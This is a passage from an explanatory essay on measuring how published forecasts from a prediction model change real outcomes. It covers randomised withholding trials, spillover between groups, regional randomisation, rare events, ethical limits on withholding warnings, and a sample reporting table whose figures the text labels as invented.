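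The developer could also combine the two tests by running a randomised trial and comparing September forecasts for published and withheld questions, instead of waiting for the final results. Ordinary September forecasts would mix the two routes, but forecasts made from cleaned sources should differ between the groups only if publication has changed the project's real chances. These forecasts also vary less than results do. If a quarter of the uncertainty disappears by September, the trial needs about 340 questions in each group instead of 1,400, provided the September forecaster fully recognises what investors have done.

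### Spillover, rare events and useful warnings

A trial can mismeasure the effect of publication if publishing one forecast affects the outcomes of other questions. Suppose investors have a fixed amount of money and move some of it from projects whose forecasts are withheld to projects whose forecasts are published. The success rate rises to 32.5% in the published group and falls to 27.5% in the withheld group. The measured effect is five points, but publishing every forecast might have no effect, because publication only moved money between projects. The trial understates the effect if investors use the published forecasts to guess the withheld ones, because publication then affects both groups.

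One solution is to randomise whole regions or markets. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a similar design, in which an employment service tries a new model in randomly selected job centres. However, projects in the same region tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information. With 50 projects per region and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the trial would need about 3.5 times as many projects as one that randomised projects individually, or roughly 95 regions in each group.

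Rare events require large samples too. Detecting a rise in the risk of a bank run from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 banks in each group. For a single event such as a presidential election, no trial can measure the forecast's effect on the result. The developer could show the forecast to a random half of a group of donors and compare what they give, but this would measure only its effect on donations. For slow events, Gower-Winter and Krempl point out that a tester must either wait for every result or analyse only the finished cases and accept a higher chance of a wrong answer.

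Reactions also depend on who publishes the forecast. Investors may ignore an unknown model in a pilot study and follow the same model two years later, after it has built a reputation. They may also trust it less if they learn that some of its numbers are random. The first trial may show much less influence than the model will eventually have, so a developer would have to repeat the trial as the audience changes.

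Some trials would be wrong even if they were practical, such as withholding a flood warning to find out how many people it saves. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate if its effect is subtle and trials are costly or unethical, unless some other method can detect its influence. This seems too strict for flood warnings, which are supposed to change what happens. Instead of withholding warnings, the developer could ask emergency managers for their plans before showing them the forecast, as in the doctor example, or compare two wordings of the same warning.

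### Reporting on a live system

Developers have few established practices to follow. Boeken and colleagues cite a review that found hardly any evaluations after deployment of the medical AI devices US regulators approved between 2015 and 2020. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) found only one earlier work on monitoring a system whose predictions affect outcomes.

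A developer who withholds some forecasts at random could publish a short table every few months. The figures here are invented:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Success rate, forecast withheld | 30% of 500 projects |
| Success rate, forecast published | 32% of 500 projects |
| Difference, with 95% confidence interval | 2 points (−3.7 to 7.7) |
| Smallest difference the trial could reliably detect | 8.2 points |
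| Echo weight, with 95% confidence interval | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.40) |

Describing this result as "no significant influence" would be true but misleading, because the interval includes the wind farm's five-point effect. The smallest detectable difference is therefore as important as the result.

The developer should also report results for each type of question separately. If publication raised the chance of success by five points for half of the questions and lowered it by five points for the other half, the overall difference would be zero. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge the same weakness in their test, which can show that an influence exists but can't rule one out when reactions vary between cases.

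If the developer retrains on published results, it could add an estimate of where the forecasts will settle. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) shows how to calculate a confidence region for that point that allows for how far the forecasts still are from it. Outside researchers could check these figures if the developer released a log of every forecast, with its publication time, the sources the model read and the result of the random draw.
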